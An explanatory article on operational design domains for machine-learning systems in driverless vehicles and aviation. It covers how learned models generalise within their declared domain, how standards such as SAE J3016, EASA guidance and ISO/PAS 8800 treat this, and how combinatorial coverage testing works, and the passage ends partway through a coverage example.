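# Generalisation of AI systems to their operational design domain, and their transfer to new domains, as a matter of safety

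## Operational design domains and what it means to generalise to one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated system, such as the roads a driverless bus may use and the weather and hours in which it may run. The term comes from driving automation, and aviation engineers have since adopted it. The concept matters most for systems built with machine learning, because nobody can tell from reading such a system's code what it will do in conditions that its training data did not contain. A system generalises to its ODD if it performs as required throughout it, including on the inputs that developers never recorded, which are the vast majority. Whether a system does so is a question of safety, and also of money when a company wants to use a working system somewhere new.

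### How a learned model gets its behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the system should do. In machine learning, a statistical algorithm infers the intended behaviour from data (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*).

A driverless shuttle may use a model to find pedestrians in camera images. To train it, engineers collect a large number of street images, and people mark the pedestrians in them. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. A training program runs an image through the formula, measures how far the output is from the human marks, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with more images, many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian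 looks like, and the final numbers determine what the model detects as one.

A formula with that many numbers can fit its training images almost perfectly and still be useless on new ones, because part of the fit may depend on coincidences in those particular images. So developers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the numbers, and the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. Each of these choices tailors the model slightly to the validation images, so the validation score slightly overstates how well the model will do on new data. Developers use the test set only after they have made all their choices, so the error on it is a fair estimate of the error on new data.

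A test score measures how well a model performs on new data gathered in the same way as its training data. A report hosted by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the data as samples of the operational context, and a sample may not represent that context well. If engineers film a street only during three dry weeks in May, neither the training set nor the test set contains rain, so a score of 99% doesn't measure how the model performs in rain. "Unseen data" can therefore mean a new picture of a familiar kind of street scene or a kind of scene that nobody filmed, and an ordinary test set covers only the familiar kind.

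In the sense that matters for safety, a system generalises when it performs as required on inputs that developers did not use in training but that come from its *intended domain*. Someone therefore has to define that domain.

### Stating the domain

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, published the standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

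For the shuttle, a short ODD might read:

- Roads: one mapped 3 km loop between a railway station and a hospital, with pedestrians and cyclists on and beside the road.
- Speed: up to 25 km/h, or up to 15 km/h in rain.
- Weather: dry or light rain (under 2.5 mm an hour). No snow, ice or fog.
- Time: between sunrise and sunset.

The shuttle is invented, but its type of ODD is realistic. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry standards association, gives predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists as the typical domain for such vehicles, and a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions for a motorway system. Every condition on the list must hold at once, so the shuttle is outside its ODD if it is snowing, even at noon on the right road. For that reason, SAE International treats a feature as having one ODD with many variables, not several ODDs.

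Parts of a system can have narrower domains than the whole. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component for aircraft take-off, specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model inside the component to sea level and above, and something else has to handle take-offs at lower altitudes.

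An ODD states what designers intended, which may differ from what the system can do. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue or risk management, rather than technical ones. The mismatch is dangerous when the ODD includes conditions the system can't handle. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) criticises the SAE wording for leaving "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and proposes defining the ODD as the subset of all possible operating conditions within which engineers designed the system to operate *safely*. This definition is clearer but still rests on design intent. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) argues that all software has an ODD by virtue of its design,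 whether or not anyone has written it down. It adds that the ODD of a system with learned parts may be hard to determine precisely in advance, and that testing provides assurance only for the parts of the ODD that were tested. Standards use the declared ODD, so showing that a learned model generalises to its ODD means showing that it works throughout the declared domain.

### Where the idea came from

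Vehicles with narrow ODDs existed long before the term. SAE International points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses, behind barriers that keep out traffic and weather. A system that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a far harder task, even if it needs more human help, and engineers wanted a way to describe that difference. The first version of J3016, issued in January 2014, used the phrase "driving mode". SAE International later replaced it with "operational design domain" because the older phrase was imprecise and left out many relevant conditions.

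Efforts to standardise the description of operational design domains followed. SAE International's *SAE best practice establishes definitions for ODD* (2020) covers a shared vocabulary that an industry consortium released in April 2020. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard published in August 2023, provides a taxonomy of conditions and a format for writing them down. Aviation already had a similar concept, the flight envelope, which fixes the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft must work properly. Kaakai and colleagues argue that machine learning changed the step after the description, where engineers have to turn the domain into a dataset.

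### The domain on paper and the domain on the street

The shuttle's ODD excludes snow, but the town may still get snow on ten days a year. It may also have a street market that spills onto the loop every Saturday, which nobody considered when defining the ODD. The *target operational domain* is the set of real conditions at the place and time of deployment. The draft international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2022) states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs in the target domain. It concludes that the boundary must be objective and that the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for an ODD exit, the moment when actual conditions leave the ODD during operation. The target domain can also be narrower than the ODD in some respects. In a desert town, the shuttle would hardly ever encounter the light rain that its ODD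 permits.

So far we have treated a domain as a set of operating conditions. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, defines the target domain the same way. But a set specifies only which conditions are included, not how often each one occurs, and failure rates depend on that frequency.

Suppose two cities both run the shuttle under the ODD above. Both have dry days and light rain, so the permitted conditions are identical. In the first city it rains on 5% of trips, in the second on 40%. Suppose also (the numbers are made up) that the shuttle fails on 1 trip in 100,000 when it is dry and on 1 in 5,000 in light rain. The overall failure probability is the average over conditions $c$, weighted by how often each occurs:

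$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

For a million trips in each city, this gives 19.5 failures in the first (9.5 in the dry and 10 in the rain) and 86 in the second (6 in the dry and 80 in the rain). The failure rate is more than four times as high in the second city, although the vehicle, the software and the ODD are the same.

If the authorities allow 30 failures per million trips, the shuttle passes in the first city and fails in the second. Test results from the first city would have been a good estimate of the failure rate there, but not of the rate in the second city.

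One way to keep the set reading is to require the shuttle to meet the limit in *every* permitted condition separately. It would then meet the limit in any city, whatever the mix of conditions. The invented shuttle would fail this test because it has 200 failures per million trips in rain, which the first city's average had hidden. The requirement also means collecting enough evidence for each condition, including the rare ones. And the problem of frequencies recurs on a smaller scale, because "light rain" is itself a mixture of drizzle at noon and rain close to the 2.5 mm limit at dusk.

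*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a target operational domain as a probability distribution over driving scenarios, on the grounds that the probability of failure depends on exposure. The paper's verbal definition of the term is closer to what ISO calls an ODD, so usage is not settled. In its example, an unchanged vehicle drives the same streets in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. The domain still changes, because the share of adverse scenarios drops from 14% to 9% in the paper's illustrative figures.

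*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The move from the dry city to the rainy one is a distribution shift entirely inside the ODD. A person or an onboard monitor may detect nothing unusual, because each rainy street resembles those in the test data and the only change is that rainy streets are more common. Real moves usually change more than the amount of rain. Rain in the second city might fall on cobbles, or on cyclists in ponchos, which would also change the failure rate in rain.

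### Generalisation, robustness, transfer and reuse

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and evidence for one then gets passed off as evidence for another.

Suppose a child on a scooter comes round the hospital corner on a damp morning. No one has filmed that child, that scooter or that exact light, but the whole scene is within the shuttle's ODD. The shuttle generalises within its ODD if it detects the child and brakes as required, and does as well in all the other scenes the ODD covers.

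*Robustness* is keeping performance acceptable when inputs are disturbed, degraded or unusual, for instance when a lorry throws mud on the camera lens on an ordinary, permitted street. Acceptable performance can be less than normal, such as slowing to walking pace. A detector might do very well on clean images and fail at the first smear. Another might overlook half of all wheelchair users whether or not the lens is muddy, so that its performance is consistent but poor. The border between generalisation and robustness depends partly on what the ODD lists. Low sun in the camera is a disturbance if the ODD omits it, but if the ODD includes it, coping with it is part of generalising. Designers sometimes blur this border on purpose. Kaakai and colleagues note that a model's own domain may be made larger than the system's to provide robustness.

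*Transfer* is using a system built for one domain in another. If the operator wins a contract in a second town, where the route crosses tram tracks and the service runs until midnight, the shuttle needs a new ODD. Good performance in the old one, however well established, does not show that the shuttle can handle tram tracks or darkness. The operator may use the shuttle unchanged, or its engineers may first retrain the model on images from the new town, which is called transfer learning. The move from the dry city to the rainy one counts as transfer on the distribution reading but not on the set reading. The distribution reading is the safer guide, given the change in the failure rate.

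*Reuse* means taking something from an earlier project instead of producing it anew, whether a model, a component or safety evidence. A firm building airport baggage tugs might buy the shuttle's pedestrian detector. The shuttle's operator might offer the second town's authorities its log of 50,000 trips without a failure. Reuse can happen without a move, since a replacement vehicle on the old loop could inherit the old detector. The operator could also move the shuttle to the second town without reusing any evidence, by repeating every test there. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that assessors tend either to accept the old evidence in full or to discard it. They find both unsatisfactory, because accepting it all leads to overconfidence and discarding it wastes information that was expensive to collect.

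### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it carries passengers round the hospital loop, within its ODD, with no more than 30 failures per million trips. Narrower claims support this one, such as that the detector finds cyclists in light rain and that the shuttle stops safely if fog comes down. Test results or analyses support each of the narrower claims. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft United Nations rules, describes the safety case as the way a manufacturer shows that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. The claim has to include the environment because a failure rate depends on both the system and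 its surroundings. If 5% of trips are rainy in the first city and 40% are in the second, a sound argument for the first city has a false conclusion in the second, even though the software is the same.

Regulators have now built on this idea. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, centred on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment, when its operating conditions may no longer match those in the safety case.

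## Why generalisation is specified as a separate property

The shuttle's safety case must include a claim that the pedestrian detector works throughout its ODD, with evidence to support it. For ordinary software, engineers support such claims by checking the code against written requirements. That method does not work for a learned model, so regulators now ask for evidence of generalisation.

### From written requirements to a declared domain

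The door lock is an ordinary part of the shuttle, and one of its written requirements is that the doors stay locked above 3 km/h. A programmer writes a few lines that compare the speed with 3 and hold the lock shut, and a tester tries them at 2, 3 and 4 km/h. Reviewers then check that each requirement leads to some code and a test, and that each piece of code leads back to a requirement, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody wanted. Nobody needs to test the lock at 17 km/h, since anyone can read the code and see that it handles 17 the same way as 4.

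EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation, the *Concept Paper* (second issue, March 2024), calls this requirements-based approach "development assurance". EASA keeps the approach for the system as a whole, but accepts that it needs significant changes for the parts of a design that rely on learning.

A pedestrian detector has a written requirement, such as finding every pedestrian within 30 metres, but no line of code implements it. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and would look much the same in a model that finds cats. Everything specific to pedestrians is in the millions of numbers adjusted during training. A reviewer can't trace the requirement to those numbers, or tell from them whether the model treats a child on a scooter the way it treats a child on foot. A successful test on one is therefore only weak evidence that the model will detect the other.

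*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys ways to gather evidence that learned components are safe enough. It locates the requirements in the training data, where the examples "encode the requirements" by showing which output should go with which input. One of the paper's examples is a model that classifies road signs for a self-driving car intended for the UK. If the engineers forget to photograph a rare sign, they in effect leave out a requirement, and nothing in the dataset shows that it is missing.

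Comparing the dataset with a declared domain reveals such omissions. EASA therefore wants two descriptions: an "operational domain" for the whole system, and a more detailed "ODD" for the learned part, which guides how engineers select, collect and prepare data. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an explainer on EASA's newest draft, the agency calls this pair a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can trace the door lock's output to the rule that produced it, but can only say that the detector's output came under conditions for which the developer declared the model fit.

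This is a weaker guarantee. Engineers still have to link the two descriptions to each other and to the finished model, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how. A declared ODD is also not proof by itself, since it records only what designers intended.

So someone has to show that performance holds across the declared domain, including on untested inputs. Reading the code was enough to establish how the door lock behaves at untested speeds, but the detector's performance on untested scenes needs separate evidence. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, interpret EASA's guidelines as requiring complete coverage of the ODD, with proof that it contains no critical gaps. EASA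 also includes generalisation in its definition of *learning assurance*, the planned activities that give confidence in a learned model. Under that definition, a learned component must satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and must also provide "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

Car engineers reached a similar conclusion in a different way. One of their main safety standards, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. If the detector overlooks the child on the scooter, nothing has malfunctioned, because the computer correctly evaluated a formula that wasn't good enough. The industry calls this a functional insufficiency and covers it in another standard, ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI.

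### How different lists divide the subject

Several groups have listed the properties that a learned component should have, and they divide those properties differently. Ashmore and colleagues want a model to be performant, robust, reusable and interpretable (people can understand how it reaches its outputs). EASA's definition covers performance, generalisation and robustness. The longest list, by Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has 30 properties (*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, 2026). They collected 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates, and dropped whatever engineers can test only on a complete system.

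| List | New inputs from the same domain | Disturbed or unusual inputs | Use in a new domain | Use in a new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | No property of its own | Robust | Reusable | Reusable |
| EASA | Generalisation | Robustness | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| Lewis and colleagues | No property of its own | Robustness | Domain adaptability | Reusability |

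Ashmore and colleagues do not list generalisation among their four properties, but they call it the central challenge of verification, the next stage of development. In verification, testers run the model on data that the team compiled independently of the training set. This data may include cases chosen to probe a particular weakness. If the error is too high, the team collects more data or trains the model again. Testers therefore establish generalisation after the model is finished, and their verdict depends heavily on whoever wrote the pass criteria.

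Lewis and colleagues divide what Ashmore and colleagues call "reusable" into two properties. *Domain adaptability* is the capability of a component trained in one domain to be used in a different but related one. *Reusability* is its capability to be used in other systems with minimal change. Moving the shuttle to the town with tram tracks requires domain adaptability, because the product stays the same but the streets change. Putting the old detector into a replacement vehicle on the old loop requires reusability. The baggage tug needs both. The distinction is useful because each property requires different evidence. In the second town, engineers need new images and new tests on them, while in the replacement vehicle they mainly need to check that the camera, computer and surrounding software still suit the detector.

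However, none of the 30 attributes is generalisation within the original domain. The nearest is *functional correctness*, which means meeting the correctness or performance requirements that the system imposes. How much this covers depends on the wording of the requirement. If the requirement is "99% on the test set", the detector can be functionally correct even if nobody has considered the rest of the ODD. *Reliability*, which means performing specified functions without failure in normal operation, is also close, but it doesn't require a developer to compare the test data with the domain.

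EASA's definition has the opposite gap, covering generalisation but not transfer to new domains. This makes sense if each approval is for one declared domain (the agency deals with reuse in separate rules).

ISO/PAS 8800 takes its safety-related properties from the general AI properties in another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and discusses them in an annex. Elsewhere, an ISO draft of the document covers distribution shift in a section on data distributions. It covers transfer learning in a section on training measures, as a technique that developers may use.

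For a company that plans to expand, the most useful list of properties would include generalisation as a separate entry, as EASA's does, and distinguish a new domain from a new product, as Lewis and colleagues do. Without the separate entry, the company could mistake a good test score for evidence about the whole ODD. It could also assume that a detector that fits easily into a new vehicle is ready for a new town if the list doesn't distinguish domains from products.

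### What 22 practitioners thought

Lewis and colleagues surveyed practitioners in August and September 2025 to check their list. Respondents were invited from organisations including a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial company, and 22 completed the survey.

The 22 respondents gave 128 answers to an open question about which properties they usually test or should test. Accuracy and related measures were by far the most common, at about 19% of the answers. The quality of the model's inferences, the delay before it answers, and bias came next, at about 6% each. Since 19% is about 24 answers, at least one respondent must have named more than one accuracy-related measure.

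Respondents then rated all 30 attributes for importance. Domain adaptability and reusability were among the five rated lowest, along with portability, replaceability and explainability. Respondents also considered these five relatively hard to test. Lewis and colleagues aren't surprised by the low ratings for attributes concerned with maintenance and later change, because most teams focus on their current needs.

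This is weak evidence, and Lewis and colleagues list the sample size as a threat to their conclusions. Even in a random sample of 22, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. More than half of the respondents had at most a reading knowledge of quality attributes. The open question also mixed what people test with what they should test, so it can't establish that they test accuracy most often. The survey does show that some working practitioners think of accuracy first and give moving a model a low priority, but not how common that view is. A few different respondents might also have changed which attributes came in the bottom five.

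The ratings also don't show that these practitioners don't care about generalisation, because it wasn't on the list. The closest items, functional correctness, reliability and robustness, were all in the top five. Practitioners gave a low rating to moving a model elsewhere, which may be right for a team with no plans to do so. Mismatches with the operational environment were among the problems respondents raised most often when asked about the difficulties of testing. One described that environment as "very, very fluid and disjoint". So some of them were aware of the problem, even though accuracy dominated the answers about what to test.

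### Is generalisation just performance, or just robustness?

One could defend leaving generalisation off the list. Write $R$ for the error rate that a model would have over all its real operation, and $\hat{R}$ for the error rate that developers measured on their test set. Then

$$R = \hat{R} + (R - \hat{R})$$

where the part in brackets is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error expected in operation and the error measured in development. Only $R$ matters to pedestrians. A detector with a measured error of 1% and no gap is exactly as dangerous as one with a measured error of 0.2% and a gap of 0.8 points. A small gap is no virtue on its own either, as a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in the test set and 10% in the street has no gap at all. So why not set a limit on $R$, call it performance, and leave it at that?

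This describes the goal correctly, but nobody can measure $R$. Developers measure $\hat{R}$ and infer $R$ from it, and two identical measurements can support very different inferences. Suppose one team tests its detector on 30 rainy images and another team uses 300, and neither detector misses anyone, so both measured miss rates are zero. If the images are independent random samples of what the shuttle encounters in rain, then at 95% confidence the first result only rules out true miss rates above about 10%, while the second rules out rates above about 1%. If the 300 images are instead consecutive video frames from one wet afternoon, they are close to being a single sample, and the second team's result is much weaker evidence than it seems.

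To judge the gap, an assessor needs to know how many images there were, how engineers chose them, whether any training images leaked into the test set, and which parts of the ODD have no images. The assessor can't work any of this out from the score alone, and a supplier whose contract mentions only performance can provide just the score.

The shorter list could cover all this with a careful performance requirement, such as a miss rate below 1% in every permitted condition, with 95% confidence, on independently collected data. But that would be a generalisation requirement under another name, so the reason for a separate entry is practical. Lewis and colleagues report that testing is still largely limited to properties of the model such as accuracy, so a requirement labelled "performance" is likely to be answered with a test score. A separate entry makes the other evidence harder to forget.

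The argument that generalisation is part of robustness also has some merit. Every new input differs from the training inputs in some way, so one could describe generalisation as robustness to those differences. Lewis and colleagues define robustness as preserving functional correctness "under specified fault modes or conditions", and this definition allows a developer to specify every condition in the ODD.

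A typical robustness test starts from an input that the model handles correctly. Testers add blur, noise or a smear of mud and check that the output stays correct. If the dataset contains no wheelchair users, testers have no such image to start from, and a detector that misses every wheelchair user can pass all of these tests. Another detector may fail only on disturbed images, so each property needs its own evidence. A developer still has to decide whether to test borderline conditions such as low sun under generalisation or robustness, and make sure that none is left out.

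EASA also treats generalisation as a separate subject in its research. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes a project on approving machine learning applications that studied generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness.

The distinction also affects what EASA will approve. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level according to how serious its failure would be, with A for the most serious. Under the second issue of the *Concept Paper*, EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A and B for aircraft, because ways of meeting some of its harder objectives don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no human labels, it accepts nothing above level D. EASA says this is because some of the methods are even less mature, and gives as an example the objective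 on generalisation bounds, which are statements that the gap is probably below a stated size. Even an excellent test score would not be enough to get such a model approved above level D.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's requirements are still proposals. The *Concept Paper* is guidance that lets manufacturers prepare, and EASA states that its objectives are not yet a definitive or detailed account of how to comply. The binding rules are to come from a rulemaking task that the agency set up partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on the second issue of the *Concept Paper*, which names generalisation in its definition of learning assurance.

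EASA published the first proposal from this task, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The specifications form a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to the regulations for individual areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

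On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA still treats generalisation as a separate property. In its conference paper from September, it suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified that a model reaches an appropriate level of performance and also meets "generalisation and robustness properties".

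For cars, ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard. In it, ISO states that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, so a manufacturer that follows it must still decide and defend how much evidence of generalisation is enough for its own vehicle.

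## Describing the domain precisely enough to test against

The shuttle's four-line ODD is detailed enough for a passenger, but a tester needs more. For example, "dry or light rain" doesn't specify how many rainy images the test set needs, or whether some of them must also show a child or low sun. To make the domain testable, engineers list the parameters that describe it, set a range for each, exclude some combinations and state how often the remaining combinations occur. They then derive requirements for the data and check whether the data cover the domain.

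### Parameters, ranges and exclusions

Engineers who list operating conditions from scratch will forget some, so those who build road vehicles can start from a published taxonomy. PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both sort conditions into three branches. Scenery covers roads, junctions and temporary structures, environmental conditions cover weather and lighting, and dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. The entry for temporary structures might well remind an engineer to include the Saturday market, but the taxonomies don't set the limits of the domain.

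For aircraft, EASA has developers derive the learned component's ODD from the system's operational domain, tracing each parameter to its counterpart where one exists. Some parameters, such as brightness, contrast or blur from a vibrating camera, appear only in the component's ODD because they describe the sensor's output. Kaakai and colleagues also list parameters for the system's health, such as whether it must still work with a failed sensor. For example, engineers have to decide whether a shuttle with one failed camera on a dry day is still inside its ODD.

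Separate ranges for each parameter usually allow combinations of values that are outside the real domain. For example, the shuttle may drive at up to 25 km/h and may drive in light rain, but 20 km/h in light rain is outside its ODD. EASA therefore lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another, and wants experts to review these dependencies along with the ranges.

Some combinations, such as snow at 25 °C, are physically impossible, and testers can drop them permanently. But the shuttle may be travelling at 20 km/h when a sudden shower starts, so the safety case has to address that combination even if the detector's coverage target excludes it.

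### What can go wrong with a data point

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a learned component may receive by where they fall relative to the domain. Their example is the take-off component whose learned model is restricted to sea level and above. The component as a whole has two parameters, airspeed (from 0 to Mach 0.4, four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitude (from −1,300 to 15,000 feet).

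| Category | Meaning | Example for the component |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a situation that can occur | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a situation that can't occur | Standing still at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
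| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that look as if they belong inside | The same point after an error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but only because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

(Their written definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case, but their examples have two.)

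The category of an operating point depends on whether the domain is that of the component or of the model inside it. Mach 0.1 at sea level is nominal for the component but an edge case for the model, because sea level is the model's lower altitude limit. The component's feasible corner case at −1,300 feet is below that limit, so it is an outlier for the model.

Engineers can easily find edge and corner cases from the ranges. Inliers and novelties are harder to find because their values look ordinary. In the novelty example, the engineers left out air temperature. Warm air changes the relation between an aircraft's speed and its Mach number, so the model responds as it should at Mach 0.225 (the numbers are schematic). Checking airspeed and altitude would not catch this. The shuttle has the same problem if its engineers list rain but not road surface, and its second town has cobbles that shine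 when wet.

An apparent outlier can also reveal a mistake in the domain's definition. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the domain's range stops at Mach 0.4, either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or someone missed a requirement and the range should have gone up to Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to find such mistakes during testing or in service, and then to widen a range or add a parameter.

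### How often each condition occurs

The shuttle failed more than four times as often in the rainy city as in the dry one, so a description without frequencies can't support a claim about the overall failure rate. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) rank the possible sources for these frequencies in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Engineers should use the first of these that is available: real-world data, a representative simulation, an assumption from physics, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They record the reason for each choice so that an assessor can challenge it.

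A separate frequency for each parameter isn't enough, because conditions depend on one another. Ice is more common in winter, and schoolchildren are more common at half past three. With ten parameters of five values each, a full table would need nearly ten million probabilities, too many to fill in by hand.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a shortcut for building a probability model of a domain. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured description of the things in the domain and how they relate. They then give the overall frequency of each option and describe the main dependencies as functions, such as how temperature varies with the season. An algorithm completes these into a full probability model, from which testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation,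 with tracks, signals, crossings and weather. This shows that engineers can write such a model for a complicated domain, but not that its probabilities are right for a particular railway. Engineers can check those by comparing the model with recorded statistics.

### From the description to the dataset

The next step is to turn the description of the domain into requirements that a data team can follow. EASA wants developers to specify how accurate and recent the data must be, their resolution and labelling, how independent the training and test sets must be, and how complete and representative each set must be. For the shuttle, one requirement might be 300 rainy images from at least 50 different days, with no two from the same pass along the street.

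EASA also wants each dataset to be unambiguously traceable to its source data through every intermediate version, and every operation along the way must be reproducible. In practice, each shuttle image would carry its date, place, camera and the value of every ODD parameter, along with a record of any cropping or relabelling. An engineer could then find the faulty conversion that turned 20,000 feet into 2,000, and every other data point it corrupted. An assessor could pick a line of the ODD and ask to see the images that cover it.

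When the team has too few images of some condition, EASA allows it to alter existing images or generate artificial ones. For the test set, EASA prefers real data but allows artificial data where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope. It also warns that simple parameters may not describe images fully enough, since nobody can codify every possible background.

### Counting combinations

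Suppose the engineers choose ten parameters for the pedestrian detector and split each into five values, dividing continuous quantities such as rainfall into bands so they can count the combinations. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 of them, and the engineers would need 2.9 billion images to have 300 of each.

They can count smaller combinations instead. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values:

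$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Every image has a value for each of the ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these 1,125 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. A dataset that contains 900 of the 1,125 pairs has 80% pairwise coverage.

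In the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, EASA asks developers to evaluate performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". It doesn't explain the choice of pairs there, but an obvious reason is that covering pairs takes fewer tests than covering every combination, and experience with ordinary software is probably another. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations of inputs could find more than 90% of software failures. If most failures depend on only a few inputs, testing every combination of all the inputs would be largely wasted effort.

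The 90% includes failures that depend on triples and quadruples of values, so testing pairs alone would find fewer. The figure also comes from software in general, where a faulty rule tends to fail whenever its conditions hold. A learned model may detect one child in the rain and miss the next, so one image per pair is weak evidence. With 300 images for every pair of values, the test set would need at least 7,500 images, which is still feasible.

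Pairs can also miss a dangerous combination of three conditions. Take just three parameters with two values each:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Midday | Adult |
| 2 | Dry | Low sun | Child |
| 3 | Rain | Midday | Child |
| 4 | Rain | Low sun | Adult |

These four tests include every pair of values, but none has a child in rain and low sun. A detector that fails only in that situation would pass all four. Larger test sets have the same weakness. With ten parameters of five values each, 40 images can show at most 40 of the 125 combinations of values for any three parameters. Covering every triple requires 15,000 combinations, compared with 1,125 for every pair. A sensible compromise would be to cover all pairs, the triples that the hazard analysis identifies, and some random combinations.

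### An attempt at complete coverage

In April 2026, Stefani and colleagues took complete coverage to mean covering every combination of parameter values, and looked for ways to make the number of combinations manageable. They grouped related parameters and used the dependencies between them to exclude combinations. They then divided each parameter into bins and listed the combinations that had no data.

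They tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). That makes 55,296,000 combinations. With so few variables, they skipped the grouping step.

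Their largest reduction came from fixing two variables. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. Next they excluded aircraft too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time remaining. They counted a vertical gap of 100 feet as dangerous, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute. So with $\tau$ seconds left, the largest gap that still matters, in feet, is

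$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$$

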